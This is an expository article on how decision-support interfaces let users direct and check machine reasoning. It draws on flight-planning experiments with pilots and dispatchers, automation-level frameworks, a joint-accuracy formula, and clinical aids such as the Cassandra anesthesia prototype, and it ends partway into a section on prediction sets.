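# User control over machine reasoning in decision-support interfaces

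## What a decision-support interface does and what control over it means

A decision-support interface is the set of displays and controls a person uses to work on a decision with a computer that draws its own inferences. Pilots use one when planning software proposes a route around bad weather, and physicians use one when an ordering system flags a dose. Researchers have built such aids since the 1970s. The first ones drew inferences from rules and models that people wrote by hand, of which the "expert systems" of the 1980s are the best known. Later ones used statistics fitted to data, and some now use language models, which are programs that produce text and can write out intermediate steps before they answer. The person has usually remained responsible for the decision but cannot see much of the inference leading to it. The functions that designers put into the interface, and who performs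 each one, determine how much of that inference the person can steer and which of its errors the person can notice in time.

Decision support lies between plain information display and full automation. A plain display, such as a weather radar screen, shows where the rain is and leaves the pilot to draw every conclusion about the flight. Full automation goes from data to action without a person in between. *Features of Computer-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Greenes, 2014) describes the standard medical case, the implanted pacemaker, whose algorithms determine when to stimulate the heart. The same machine can also automate some decisions and support others. A hospital ventilator adjusts some pressures and flow rates by itself, but a clinician chooses the settings that guide it after looking at the device's data and at blood tests.

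The balance varies a good deal even within decision support. Greenes describes several arrangements for software that physicians use to order drugs and procedures. The software can block a dose outside the safe range or leave that dose off the menu. It can show a warning that the physician may override by typing a justification. It can present a standard set of orders for the physician to customize. Or it can let the physician write orders freely and comment on them afterwards, as critiquing systems do. A hospital could truthfully say that the physician decides in every arrangement, but what the physician can do differs considerably between them.

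### Five functions, with a storm as the example

Suppose a line of thunderstorms has grown across the route of an airliner, and the pilot has a computer that can plan routes. (Flight planning is also the setting of an important experiment on what a computer's proposal does to the person who judges it.)

*Generating* means producing candidate answers, which here are routes around the storm or through a gap in it. The computer may draw them, the pilot may sketch them, or the pilot may choose the first leg and let the computer complete the rest. When the computer proposes one complete route for the pilot to accept or reject, that route is a recommendation.

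*Selecting* means choosing one candidate. The pilot may pick from a list of three, or the computer may rank the three and highlight the top one, which does part of the selecting for the pilot. An override, where the pilot replaces the computer's route with another, is also a form of selecting.

*Modifying* means changing a candidate or the reasoning behind it. The pilot can drag a waypoint on the map, which changes the answer but not the computer's reasoning. The pilot can also change a premise ("assume the storm moves east at 30 knots"), a weight (time matters less than smoothness), an intermediate step, or a constraint (a condition the solution must meet, such as 40 miles of clearance from any storm cell). The computer has to solve the problem again after any of these four changes.

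*Evaluating* means judging a candidate against some standard. The computer and the user can each evaluate the other's candidates. For example, the computer can calculate the fuel burn of a route the pilot drew and report that the reserve is too small (a critique), and the pilot can check whether the forecast behind the computer's route is still current.

*Alerting* means drawing the user's attention, without being asked, to something that may need a decision. The computer detects that the storm has turned toward the new route and sounds a chime.

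| Function | Who performs it | What it lets the user direct | What it lets the user check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generating | User, computer or both | Which routes the computer works on, if the pilot can draw one or ask for others | Whether a route the pilot had in mind is missing from the list |
| Selecting | Usually the user; both, if the computer ranks the routes | Nothing in the reasoning, only which route takes effect | The listed routes against one another |
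| Modifying | Usually the user, after which the computer recalculates | Premises, constraints, weights or steps | How far the answer depends on the item the pilot changed |
| Evaluating | User, computer or both | Nothing by itself, though a poor result gives a reason to modify | Fuel, time and clearance, and whether the stated grounds hold |
| Alerting | Computer, sometimes at a threshold the user sets | What counts as worth an interruption, if the pilot can set it | Whether the pilot has missed something of a kind the computer monitors |

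The functions depend on each other. A pilot who carefully compares three routes still cannot choose a fourth that the planner never generated, and nothing on the screen will show that the fourth was better. Evaluation similarly depends on modification. If the pilot discovers that the planner used an old forecast but cannot enter the new one, the pilot can only reject the route and plan another by hand in whatever time remains.

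### Directing, checking and the feeling of control

People often use "control" to mean both directing and checking, which the last two columns of the table separate. *Directing* is changing what the computer reasons about, or the premises, steps or goal of its reasoning. *Checking* is finding out whether the computer's reasoning or answer is right before acting on it.

An interface can let users direct its reasoning without letting them check it, or the reverse. A flight planner might have a dozen settings for fuel reserve, storm clearance, altitude and arrival time, but return only a single line on a map. The pilot can direct a great deal but check almost nothing, because the line doesn't show which wind data or storm position produced it. Another planner might show the forecast it used for each leg, the hour of that forecast and the expected fuel burn, but have only one button, marked "accept".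 Its pilot is well placed to catch a mistake but can't correct it inside the system.

Directing the planner can also help the pilot check it. If the pilot raises the required clearance from 20 miles to 40 and the route does not change, the old route may already have had 40 miles of clearance, or the planner may no longer have the storm's position. A few such trials can expose an error that no static display would have shown, provided that recalculating takes seconds and the pilot has some idea of what should happen.

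*Effective control* means that the user's action changes the outcome as the user intended, while *felt control* is the user's sense of having that influence. A user can have either without the other. Suppose the planner has a slider for passenger comfort, but the fuel constraint is so tight that only one route satisfies it. When the pilot moves the slider, the display refreshes and the route stays the same. The pilot may feel more in charge than someone without a slider, but has no more effect on the flight. Conversely, a clearance limit that a pilot set before takeoff may keep every later route away from the storm, yet the pilot may feel little control because the routes appear without being requested.

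Menus limit control more subtly. When order-entry software leaves dangerous doses off the list, the physician chooses freely among the remaining ones, and that choice does take effect. But the list's designers have already decided which doses to offer, and nothing prompts a physician to dispute the absence of a dose they never see. Hospitals want this restriction for most patients, but when a patient needs an unusual dose, the physician loses effective control and may not notice.

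Perception also affects whether people take control when they can. In a study by Roy and colleagues, which Hornbæk summarizes in *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*, people operating a simulated crane chose between continuing with automation and doing the task by hand. Their choice depended on how accurate they thought the automation was and how easy the task was to do themselves. This leaves open whether their perception was correct, but it is a reason for caution with questionnaires. Asking pilots whether they felt in control measures only felt control. To measure effective control, an experimenter has to record what the pilots were trying to achieve and compare it with the resulting route.

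### Brittleness and the person in the loop

The usual reason for involving a person when a computer can plan the route is *brittleness*, the tendency of a system to fail in situations that its designers did not anticipate or model. A brittle planner may route aircraft well around many ordinary storms, then send one to an airport that closed an hour ago because it has no way to represent closures. Such a failure often gives no warning, since the planner computes a bad route the same way it computes a good one.

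Greenes traces the problem in medicine to two sources. Some of what an experienced clinician knows about a patient never enters the computer, or enters it in a form that the clinician can use better than the program can. The program's model of the decision also omits some considerations that physicians routinely weigh, even some that could have been encoded. He concludes that the physician has to check whether a recommendation is reasonable and appropriate before acting on it. He was writing in 2014 about systems he called relatively unsophisticated, and language models have since made written nuance much easier for programs to handle. Missing data are harder to solve, because no program can use a fact that nobody recorded, such as the look of a patient or the turbulence the pilot feels right now.

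The usual remedy was therefore to keep a person "in the loop" by requiring a human to approve or carry out what the computer proposes. People know things the model leaves out, so a person at the end of the process is expected to catch the cases in which that matters. This assumes that the person will recognize those cases, but the remedy tends to create working conditions that make them harder to recognize. The National Research Council (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, observed that over 15 years automation had produced more and more jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Someone who only watches gets less practice in the task and has less reason to form an independent view of the situation before the alarm sounds.

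The phrase "in the loop" also doesn't specify when the person acts. It covers both a pilot who sets the minimum distance from storms before the planner starts and one who presses "accept" at the end. If the planner uses an outdated forecast, the first pilot's setting doesn't correct for it, and the second pilot can catch the problem only if the interface shows the forecast's age. To compare such arrangements, researchers needed a way to describe what the person does and what the machine does.

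### Levels, functions and stages of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their manipulators and sensors, and how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. It set out the oldest influential scheme, which has ten levels. At the first, the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At the second, the computer helps by determining the options, and at the third it also suggests one, which the human need not follow. At the fifth, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at the sixth it informs the human in time to stop the action. From the seventh level up, the computer does the whole job. It always tells the human what it did at the seventh, only if asked at the eighth, and only if it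 decides the human should be told at the ninth. At the tenth, the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

The scale is easy to remember, and it gave engineers a common way to describe degrees of automation, which they had often treated as all or nothing. But one number cannot show which function the designers automated. For example, two route planners might each suggest a single route for the pilot to follow or ignore. One works from the fuel reserve, clearance and latest storm report that the pilot entered beforehand, while the other works from premises that nobody on board can access. Both are at level three, although the first gives the pilot much more control over the route. The scale also encourages the idea that each step of automation must reduce human control. The planner with adjustable premises is a counterexample, since it fully automates the search for a route but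 gives the pilot more influence over the result than a list of ready-made routes would.

The natural reply is to keep the levels but assign them separately for each function. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) split a control task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined each level of automation by whether the human, the computer or both performed each function. To test whether the allocation matters, they had thirty people work through simulation trials of a complex, changing control task at various levels of automation. The automation failed several times during the trials so that the researchers could see how well people recovered.

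The results differed by function. Automating implementation helped performance most while everything worked, but people recovered worse from failures when implementation had been automated. Automating selection lowered workload and raised situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next), but improved performance only slightly. Oddly, performance was significantly worse when human and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. One possible explanation is that people working jointly had to read the computer's options as well as devise their own. A study of thirty people on one simulated task is too small to settle how joint generation turns out in a cockpit or a clinic, but it does show that the amount of human involvement is a poor guide to performance unless one specifies which function the human is involved in.

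Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, revised Sheridan's earlier single scale by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding on an action and implementing the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the storm case, a planner might collect weather data automatically (high automation), project the storm's track (high), offer three routes without ranking them (moderate) and leave the flying to the pilot (low). Two systems with the same overall amount of automation can therefore have quite different profiles across the four stages. The model was also meant as a practical basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Its premise is that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it.

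It is less clear how well such schemes predict behavior. Kaber himself later opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* with a critical review of them. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports conceptual criticisms from the review, including that designers should not use some of the levels at all. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of this in their reply. They argued that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions have diverged frustratingly from what observers see in real operations. They want researchers to study the problems that designers of working systems face instead of artificial tasks. Their criticism applies to the four-stage profile as much as to the single scale, and it is a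 reason not to use either to forecast how a new interface will perform. Both multi-part schemes remain useful for describing which function has moved between the user and the machine.

Both schemes have a gap where user control is concerned, because neither has a separate place for modifying or evaluating. Monitoring, generating and selecting correspond fairly closely to alerting, generating and selecting in the storm example, and implementation comes after the decision. But both schemes only assign each function to the human, the computer or both. They don't cover whether the human can look inside a function that the computer performs, change a premise and run it again.

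### Measuring how well user and computer decide together

Comparing interfaces requires some measure of *joint performance*, the quality of the decisions that user and computer reach together. For recommendations a simple one is available. Let the computer be right with probability *a*. The user accepts its right answers at rate *C* and its wrong answers at rate *W*. After rejecting an answer the user decides alone and is right with probability *r*. Then

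joint accuracy = *a*[*C* + (1 − *C*)*r*] + (1 − *a*)(1 − *W*)*r*

The first term covers cases where the computer was right and the user either accepted its answer or rejected it but found a right answer anyway. The second term covers cases where the computer was wrong, so a good outcome requires the user to reject its answer and find a better one. *W* measures how often users accept wrong answers (*overreliance*), and 1 − *C* measures how often they reject right ones (*underreliance*).

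Suppose a computer is right 80 percent of the time, and its user accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 70 percent of its wrong ones (*W* = 0.7). After rejecting an answer, the user is right 60 percent of the time. Cases where the computer is right contribute 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.768 to joint accuracy, and cases where it is wrong contribute 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036. The total is 0.804, only 0.4 percentage points better than the computer alone. If a better display lowers *W* to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the second contribution doubles and joint accuracy rises to 0.84.

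Subtracting *a* from the formula shows why the first result is so small. The user adds (1 − *a*)(1 − *W*)*r* by correcting wrong answers and loses *a*(1 − *C*)(1 − *r*) by replacing right answers with wrong ones. With the first set of numbers, the gain is 0.036 and the loss is 0.032. If the user accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the pair's accuracy falls between *a* and *r*, so the pair can outperform both of its members only if *C* and *W* differ.

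| *a* | *C* | *W* | *r* | Joint accuracy | Compared with the computer alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.804 | +0.004 |
| 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.840 | +0.040 |
| 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.832 | +0.032 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.921 | −0.029 |

The third row shows that a user who is better at finding a replacement can help almost as much as one who is better at spotting errors. In the last row, the user behaves exactly as in the first, but the computer makes fewer errors, so the user has fewer to correct and more right answers to overturn by mistake. As a result, the user's interventions do more harm than good.

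Better checking lowers *W* or raises *C* in the formula. Directing can raise *a*, since a planner with the current storm position makes fewer mistakes. It can also raise *r* if a user who rejects a route can correct a premise and have the computer try again, instead of starting from a blank map. The formula does not fit interfaces in which the user decides first and the computer comments afterwards, because the user has no complete answer to accept or reject.

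It also assumes that *r* is the same whether the rejected answer was right or wrong. This is tolerable for routes, since several may be acceptable and a pilot who discards a good one can find another. The assumption is false for a yes-or-no decision, because rejecting a right "yes" leaves only the wrong "no". In that case *r* is 0 when the computer was right and 1 when it was wrong, and the first example gives 0.78, which is worse than the computer alone. A less obvious problem arises when the situations that the computer gets wrong are also hard for people. If the pilot in the first example still finds a good route 60 percent of the time after rejecting a right answer, but only 30 percent of the time after rejecting a wrong one, joint accuracy falls to 0.786, again below the computer's 0.8.

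## Generating options: what happens when the computer proposes a solution

The joint-accuracy formula also assumes that seeing the computer's answer does not make the user less able to find a better one, which may be wrong. A pilot who starts from a finished route may study different parts of the weather map than a pilot who has to draw one, and may know less about the storm when judging the route. If so, the proposal makes the pilot less able to catch its errors. To test this, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave airline pilots the same problems and weather data but different amounts of help in generating routes.

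### Three versions of one flight planner

Their program, the Flight Planning Testbed, ran on a desktop computer with two screens. The left screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route and whatever weather the pilot chose to overlay, such as radar, fronts or winds. The pilot could switch between current weather and a one-hour forecast. The right screen listed the legs of a route with their altitudes and turbulence, and compared arrival time and remaining fuel for up to four routes.

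In the *sketching* version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on a series of navigational fixes (the named points that airways connect), and the computer worked out altitudes, fuel and arrival time. The *constraints* version kept the sketching tool and also let the pilot set a maximum turbulence, a maximum precipitation and a destination, then ask for the shortest route that satisfied them. The *automatic* version had both tools, and as soon as the computer detected a problem with the original route, it also displayed its own route, calculated with limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. Pilots in this group were told they could accept the suggestion, keep the original plan or develop their own.

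Thirty pilots from eight major airlines volunteered, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers assigned ten at random to each version, trained them on it for about an hour and a half, and gave everyone the same four cases in the same order. The pilots talked aloud as they worked so the researchers could follow what each one was considering.

The counts below are out of ten pilots. A "class" of route is a general way around the weather, such as north or south of the storm. A pilot explored a class in detail by putting a flight plan for it on the screen.

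| Case | What the pilots did | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Chose the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| | Explored more than one class | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | Went north, the faster way | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| | Explored both north and south | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
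| | Explored more than one class | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | Went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| | Explored more than one class | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### Drawing a route one leg at a time

In Case 1, each pilot was five minutes into a flight with a solid line of thunderstorms ahead. The storm tops reached 37,000 feet, above the aircraft's limit of 33,000, and the forecast showed the only gap closing. All thirty pilots went north. The computer's route also went north but cut close to the storm. Nine of the ten pilots in both the constraints group and the automatic group chose it, but only two of the ten sketchers did. Six sketchers stayed farther from the storm. Layton and colleagues considered all of these routes reasonable, so there was no error to catch, but the case shows how the sketchers came to stay farther away.

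At one fix, the route could either continue along the north side of the storm or start turning south toward the destination. A sketcher had to choose the next fix himself, so he had to zoom in on that part of the map, where he could see that the shorter leg ran near the forecast storm. Several sketchers began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go," one said. The 18 pilots who took the computer's route did not have to make that choice. They looked at the whole route on the national map, often without displaying the airways, and decided it looked fine.

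These pilots did check the route. One pilot in the constraints group asked for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation, confirmed that the result was shorter than the original and would leave plenty of fuel, and accepted it. Each check was sensible, but none could reveal an error in the forecast. Sketching a route made pilots decide which way to go at the edge of the storm, whereas pilots given a finished route judged whether it was acceptable as a whole.

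Pilots in the constraints group directed the search by setting the limits and requesting the route themselves, yet their choices in Case 1 matched those of pilots who received a route without asking. They could specify how much bad weather was acceptable, but not how much the computer should allow for error in the forecast.

Sketching also had drawbacks, even in Case 1, where two sketchers left the original route at a later fix than the best one and used more fuel as a result. The effect was larger in Case 2, where the pilots could go around either end of a line of storms. The southern storm looked smaller on radar, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of ten sketchers went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took 8 minutes longer. Three sketchers had not displayed the winds.

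The pilots with computer-generated routes did better in Case 2, but they were not necessarily better informed. Only three of the ten pilots in the constraints group looked at the winds, compared with seven of the ten sketchers. Nine of the ten constraints pilots still went north. The computer had included the winds in its calculations, so a pilot could accept the right route for incomplete reasons.

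### A proposal that took the forecast as certain

The researchers chose Case 3 because the computer's suggestion was poor. Thunderstorms were scattered along the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet. With limits of no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer returned an eastern route that passed between two large, severe storms, extremely close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer thunderstorms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have merged. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer returned a more reasonable western route.

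The stricter safety limits produced the worse route because the program searched the forecast map as though it were exact. In effect, a leg that narrowly missed a forecast storm counted as no worse than one that missed it by a wide margin. The eastern route therefore met the strict limits on the map, even though a small forecast error could put the aircraft in a storm. A pilot who knows Texas weather would worry about such an error, but the program had no representation of forecast error.

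Four pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, as did three in the constraints group and one sketcher. The automatic version had suggested this route to all ten of its users at the start, while the constraints version showed it only if the pilot asked for a route with the strict limits.

Sketching did not reliably protect people either. The sketcher who chose the eastern route had zoomed in around Denver and was planning one fix at a time. The forecast showed storms south of Pueblo, so he turned east to avoid them and ended up drawing the same route between two storms that the computer would have suggested. The close-up view, which had helped sketchers notice risk in Case 1, kept him from comparing the eastern and western routes as a whole. He had also used the forecast for a part of the flight only minutes away, when current weather showed no storms south of Pueblo.

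Other sketchers avoided the poor route, but two of them made six attempts each before settling on a route, and another went all the way around the eastern side of the weather, using 24 percent more fuel than the western route required. Layton and colleagues concluded that telling designers to avoid automation so that people stay involved is too simple. People who stay involved still make mistakes, and the designer has to compare those mistakes with the computer's.

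In Case 4, the form of help made little difference. A single storm near Dallas left about three plausible choices: north, south or over the top. The northern route saved about 2 percent of the fuel and three minutes, but the storm was drifting north and pilots normally prefer to pass upwind of storms. Seven pilots in the automatic group went north as suggested, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Any pilot could find all of so few alternatives, so the computer could contribute less and was perhaps less likely to mislead.

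### Why "overreliance" explains so little

The four pilots in the automatic group who chose the eastern route accepted a wrong answer from the computer, which is overreliance by the usual definition. Layton and colleagues did not dispute the count, but they objected to "overreliance" as an explanation because it suggests that these pilots trusted the computer and stopped thinking. But nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored more than one class of route in Case 3, compared with five pilots in the sketching group and three in the constraints group.

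That count may favor the automatic group somewhat. The computer had already shown an eastern route, so a pilot who drew a single western route probably had two classes to compare, while a sketcher had to draw both. Even so, a pilot who drew an alternative was not blindly accepting the computer's suggestion.

The records of what the pilots did are more revealing. One pilot in the automatic group started by comparing the suggested route with the original, before looking at any weather. He then compared the routes against the weather and sketched a western alternative. The turbulence display predicted moderate turbulence along the last third of the western route, so he rejected it and took the eastern route the computer had suggested. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western one. Several others in his group did much the same. They eliminated the western route on one criterion instead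 of weighing it against the eastern route as a whole, then accepted the computer's suggestion because it was the only candidate left.

The comparison also unfairly favored the eastern route, in a way that the pilots could easily miss. The computer had selected that route because the forecast showed no turbulence or precipitation along it, so checking it on the turbulence display only repeated the same test. The western route had not been screened this way, and the display showed turbulence along it. The eastern route's weakness was its sensitivity to forecast error, which neither screen showed. A pilot could check both routes conscientiously with the tools provided and still conclude that the eastern one was cleaner.

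The explanation affects what a designer would do next. If pilots trusted the computer too much, the designer might add a warning that its suggestions can be wrong. But a warning would not help much if the pilots had already looked for problems and their display could not show the important one. The designer would then do better to show how the route would fare if the storm moved 30 miles from its forecast position.

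Layton and colleagues experienced the same effect themselves. They predicted in general terms that a computer-generated route would make pilots think less about uncertainty, and built Case 3 to test this. But they did not notice that the prediction also applied to Case 1, where they had looked at the computer's route and overlooked the same uncertainty as the pilots who accepted it. They recommended that designers work out predictions for specific scenarios and test them on users.

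### How much ten pilots per group can show

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, the longer account of this study by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. This is the kind of result most quoted from the study, and the ratio is accurate, but it compares very small numbers, one pilot in ten against four in ten. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.30, so random assignment alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30 percent of the time if the versions made no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for four in ten runs from about 12 to 74 percent. A study would need more than thirty pilots per version to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 10 and 40 percent.

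The evidence from Case 1 is much stronger. Two in ten against nine in ten gives a *p* of about 0.005 on the same test. Case 2 falls in between. The published chi-square test of all three groups gives *p* < 0.044, but that test is unreliable with counts this low, and an exact test gives about 0.09. The experiment thus shows fairly convincingly that a finished proposal changes the route people choose. It provides weaker evidence that bad proposals lead to bad decisions, and that evidence depends largely on the pilots' recorded reasoning in Case 3.

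The fixed order of the cases further complicates the result. By Case 3, pilots in the automatic group had seen the computer suggest two good routes in a row. Some may have accepted the third because the first two were good, rather than because they saw it before studying the weather. The order is realistic, since a working planner would also be right most of the time, but the experiment cannot separate the influence of the proposal from that of the computer's record.

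Even taken at face value, the counts are not enough to decide which version an airline should buy. Suppose its pilots plan routes around 1,000 storms in a year, of which 300 resemble Case 2 and 10 resemble Case 3. The sketching version would send 120 flights on routes about eight minutes slower, and the automatic version would send none. In situations like Case 3, the automatic version would produce four poor routes, compared with one from sketching. The choice depends on how dangerous the poor routes are, whether another safeguard would catch them and how often situations like Case 3 arise. The experiment measured none of these.

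### The dispatchers and the 1997 paper

In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the pilot experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who also plan routes, but from the ground and for many flights. They examined when computer-generated plans improve or worsen people's planning and how these plans change people's thinking. They also examined how well dispatchers recognize situations that require a new plan.

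Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, then reported on the 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers together. They concluded that a suggestion presented early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can influence how the person assesses the situation and evaluates the alternatives. When the system's brittleness results in a poor suggestion, this influence can lead the person to a poor decision.

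The conclusion challenges the practice of keeping a person in the loop as a safeguard. If the computer's proposal has already affected which data the person looked at and which alternatives seem worth considering, the final judgement is less independent than it appears on an organization chart.

The paper also traced brittleness to causes other than designers failing to anticipate a situation. Designers may simplify the model on purpose to save money or time, misjudge how the system will behave, or implement their design incorrectly. The planner's treatment of forecasts seems closest to a deliberate simplification, since the researchers knew about it and could choose a case that exposed it. Even a known limitation is dangerous if the user does not think of it when making a decision.

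The paper's emphasis on early suggestions deserves some caution because none of the three versions withheld the computer's route until the pilot had chosen his own. The design therefore did not compare early advice with late advice, though other experiments have tested advice that arrives after the user's own judgement. Pilots who requested a route and pilots who received one automatically made nearly the same choices in Cases 1 and 3. The pilot data are therefore better evidence of the effect of having a complete route to react to than of the effect of exactly when it appears.

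Layton and colleagues had suggested a remedy that keeps the computer's help with the search. The computer could present the best route of each class, such as one north and one south of the storm, and the user would then have to look at the weather to choose between them. The researchers offered this as speculation and warned that users might fixate on the suggested routes and miss a better one.

### Supporting the pilot before there is a decision to make

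Thirty years after the original pilot study, researchers in Germany tried a different approach to the same problem. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied diversions, in which a technical failure, a medical emergency or weather prevents a flight from reaching its destination and the pilots have to choose another airport. Pilots prepare for this decision even on uneventful flights by keeping track of nearby airports and maintaining a plan B. The researchers asked whether a computer could help with this preparation instead of presenting a solution at the end.

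They built four versions of a diversion aid. All four showed nearby airports on a map and in a table, with runways, weather, other operational information, flying time and fuel remaining on arrival. The *baseline* version showed only this. In the *recommendations* version, the pilot selected the type of emergency, and the computer then sorted the table by its own evaluation and marked up to three airports. Yellow and red highlights showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed. The *continuous support* version gave unobtrusive hints throughout normal flight about possible limitations at surrounding airports, but never recommended one. The *combined* version gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

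Zhang and colleagues had 32 professional pilots make a series of diversion decisions with these aids, and distinguished two ways of using them. In *forward reasoning*, the pilot works from the facts of the situation toward an airport. In *backward reasoning*, the pilot starts with the recommended airport and checks it against the data. Most pilots who accepted the computer's route in the 1994 study reasoned backward in this sense, while the sketchers had to reason forward.

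The researchers expected continuous support to reduce overreliance but to slow pilots down. They found that it let pilots think more about considerations the system did not cover. The recommendations version constrained that thinking, which *Beyond Recommendations* links to greater overreliance, as in earlier work. Recommendations alone did not save the time one might expect, because reviewing them cancelled out the benefit of having good options brought forward. The combined version did lead to faster decisions, probably because its users already knew the airports when the recommendations appeared and had less to review.

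The 1994 suggestion was that several options might keep users thinking. The recommendations version offered up to three airports and still narrowed the pilots' thinking, so the number of options alone is evidently not enough. The test is imperfect, though, because the computer picked the airports it rated highest, which may all share the same weakness. Offering the best northern route and the best southern route around a storm, for example, would at least force users to compare different approaches.

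When an emergency interrupted normal flight, pilots using continuous support tended to fall back into backward reasoning, even though the hints had encouraged them to reason forward until then. The researchers concluded that continuous support needs additional measures to remain effective during such interruptions. This is important for a diversion aid because diversion decisions usually start with one.

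The pilots disagreed strongly about the value of recommendations but did not dismiss them altogether. A recommendation was useful when a pilot already favored an airport and the computer either confirmed that choice or gave the pilot a reason to reconsider. The same proposal can therefore narrow or widen a pilot's thinking, depending on whether the pilot already has an idea to compare it with.

A computer can also suggest where to look without proposing an answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool by Lindvall and colleagues that directs pathologists to parts of an image that may contain a tumor. It doesn't show how the program classified those parts, so pathologists have no computer diagnosis to defend or reject. Its designers set it to miss as few tumors as possible, which produces more false leads but lets a pathologist who finds nothing in the suggested regions be fairly confident that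 the rest of the image is clear too. The pathologist still depends on the computer for where to look, and a tumor outside the suggested regions would be easy to miss.

### Letting the user propose first

In an operating-room study, the clinicians named a diagnosis first and the computer then added alternatives. In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) observed 14 teams, each with one anesthesiologist and one anesthetic nurse, during a simulated operation. The patient, a computer-controlled manikin, developed malignant hyperthermia, a rare and life-threatening reaction to certain anesthetic drugs. Its early signs could point to many other conditions. Seven teams worked as usual and seven had an aid called Cassandra on a touchscreen above the patient.

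The aid, Cassandra, did nothing until the team entered a tentative diagnosis. It then displayed that diagnosis with its symptoms in order of importance, marked which symptoms were present, and listed six alternative diagnoses in order of probability. The team could correct the status of any symptom. Cassandra was a prototype, and a researcher in the next room supplied the updates that a finished product would produce automatically.

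The teams without the aid varied widely. Many settled on malignant hyperthermia early, after the patient's carbon dioxide level rose, without ordering the blood gas analysis that would have made the diagnosis more reliable. They seldom discussed alternatives aloud. Their anesthesiologists often phoned a senior physician, but in five of six teams the call did not influence the decision, because the anesthesiologist had already decided and used the call as justification.

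All seven teams with the aid ordered the blood gas analysis. Most worked through the displayed symptoms one by one, often in the order on the screen, and compared the diagnosis with the alternatives. Nurses contributed more to the reasoning because they could see which symptom the anesthesiologist was considering. They also reported a lower workload than nurses in the other group, but the anesthesiologists' workload did not differ significantly between groups.

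The extra checking did not cause a statistically significant delay. Teams with the aid took an average of 545 seconds to reach a final diagnosis, and teams without it took 519. The paper reports *p* = 0.412, which is close to the one-sided value, but the two-sided test it describes gives about 0.84. With only seven teams per group and times that varied by several minutes, the study could easily have missed a delay that would matter to a patient.

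The aid widened the set of diagnoses that teams considered, but it narrowed their attention in other ways. Teams with the aid consulted the senior physician later and asked the surgeons fewer questions that might have ruled out a surgical cause. Their methods also became more alike. This helps if the aid displays the right symptoms to check. If the list omits an important symptom, many teams might miss it, whereas teams using their own methods might not.

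The accuracy of the two groups is difficult to compare because the simulation ended only when the team ordered the drug for malignant hyperthermia, so every team eventually reached the correct diagnosis. Teams using the aid had also suspected this diagnosis for some time before committing to it, so the aid mostly helped them confirm a correct idea. A harder test would be to give the aid to teams that began with a wrong diagnosis, or to leave the correct diagnosis out of its six alternatives.

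## Selecting, adjusting and overriding the computer's answer

Once the computer has finished reasoning, the interface's rules determine what the user can still change. Some interfaces accept only an answer that is on the computer's list. Clinicians using Cassandra could order any drug they wanted, so a team could have treated the right diagnosis even if the list had omitted it.

Suppose the storm planner calculated a route from an hour-old radar image, and the storm has since moved 60 miles. The pilot's options for dealing with that route depend on which of four controls the interface offers.

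| Control | What the pilot can do | What this can correct | What it cannot correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting or rejecting | Take the route or refuse it | Keeps a bad route from taking effect | Leaves the pilot without a route |
| Choosing from a list | Pick one of three routes | A poor ranking, if a better route is on the list | An error that all three routes share |
| Adjusting within limits | Move any waypoint by up to 20 miles | Small errors | The 60-mile error |
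| Replacing (an override) | Draw a different route | An error of any size, if the pilot notices it and can plan a better route | The pilot's own mistakes |

None of these controls corrects the reasoning behind the route. The planner still has the old storm position, so it will make the same mistake on the next request. Developers can study the record of overrides and fix the program later, but that won't help the current flight.

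### Choosing from a prediction set

If users must choose from a list, it matters how often the list omits the right answer. A *prediction set* is a list that keeps the rate of such omissions close to an error rate chosen in advance. A program called a classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the set contains every label that these probabilities do not rule out at the chosen error rate.

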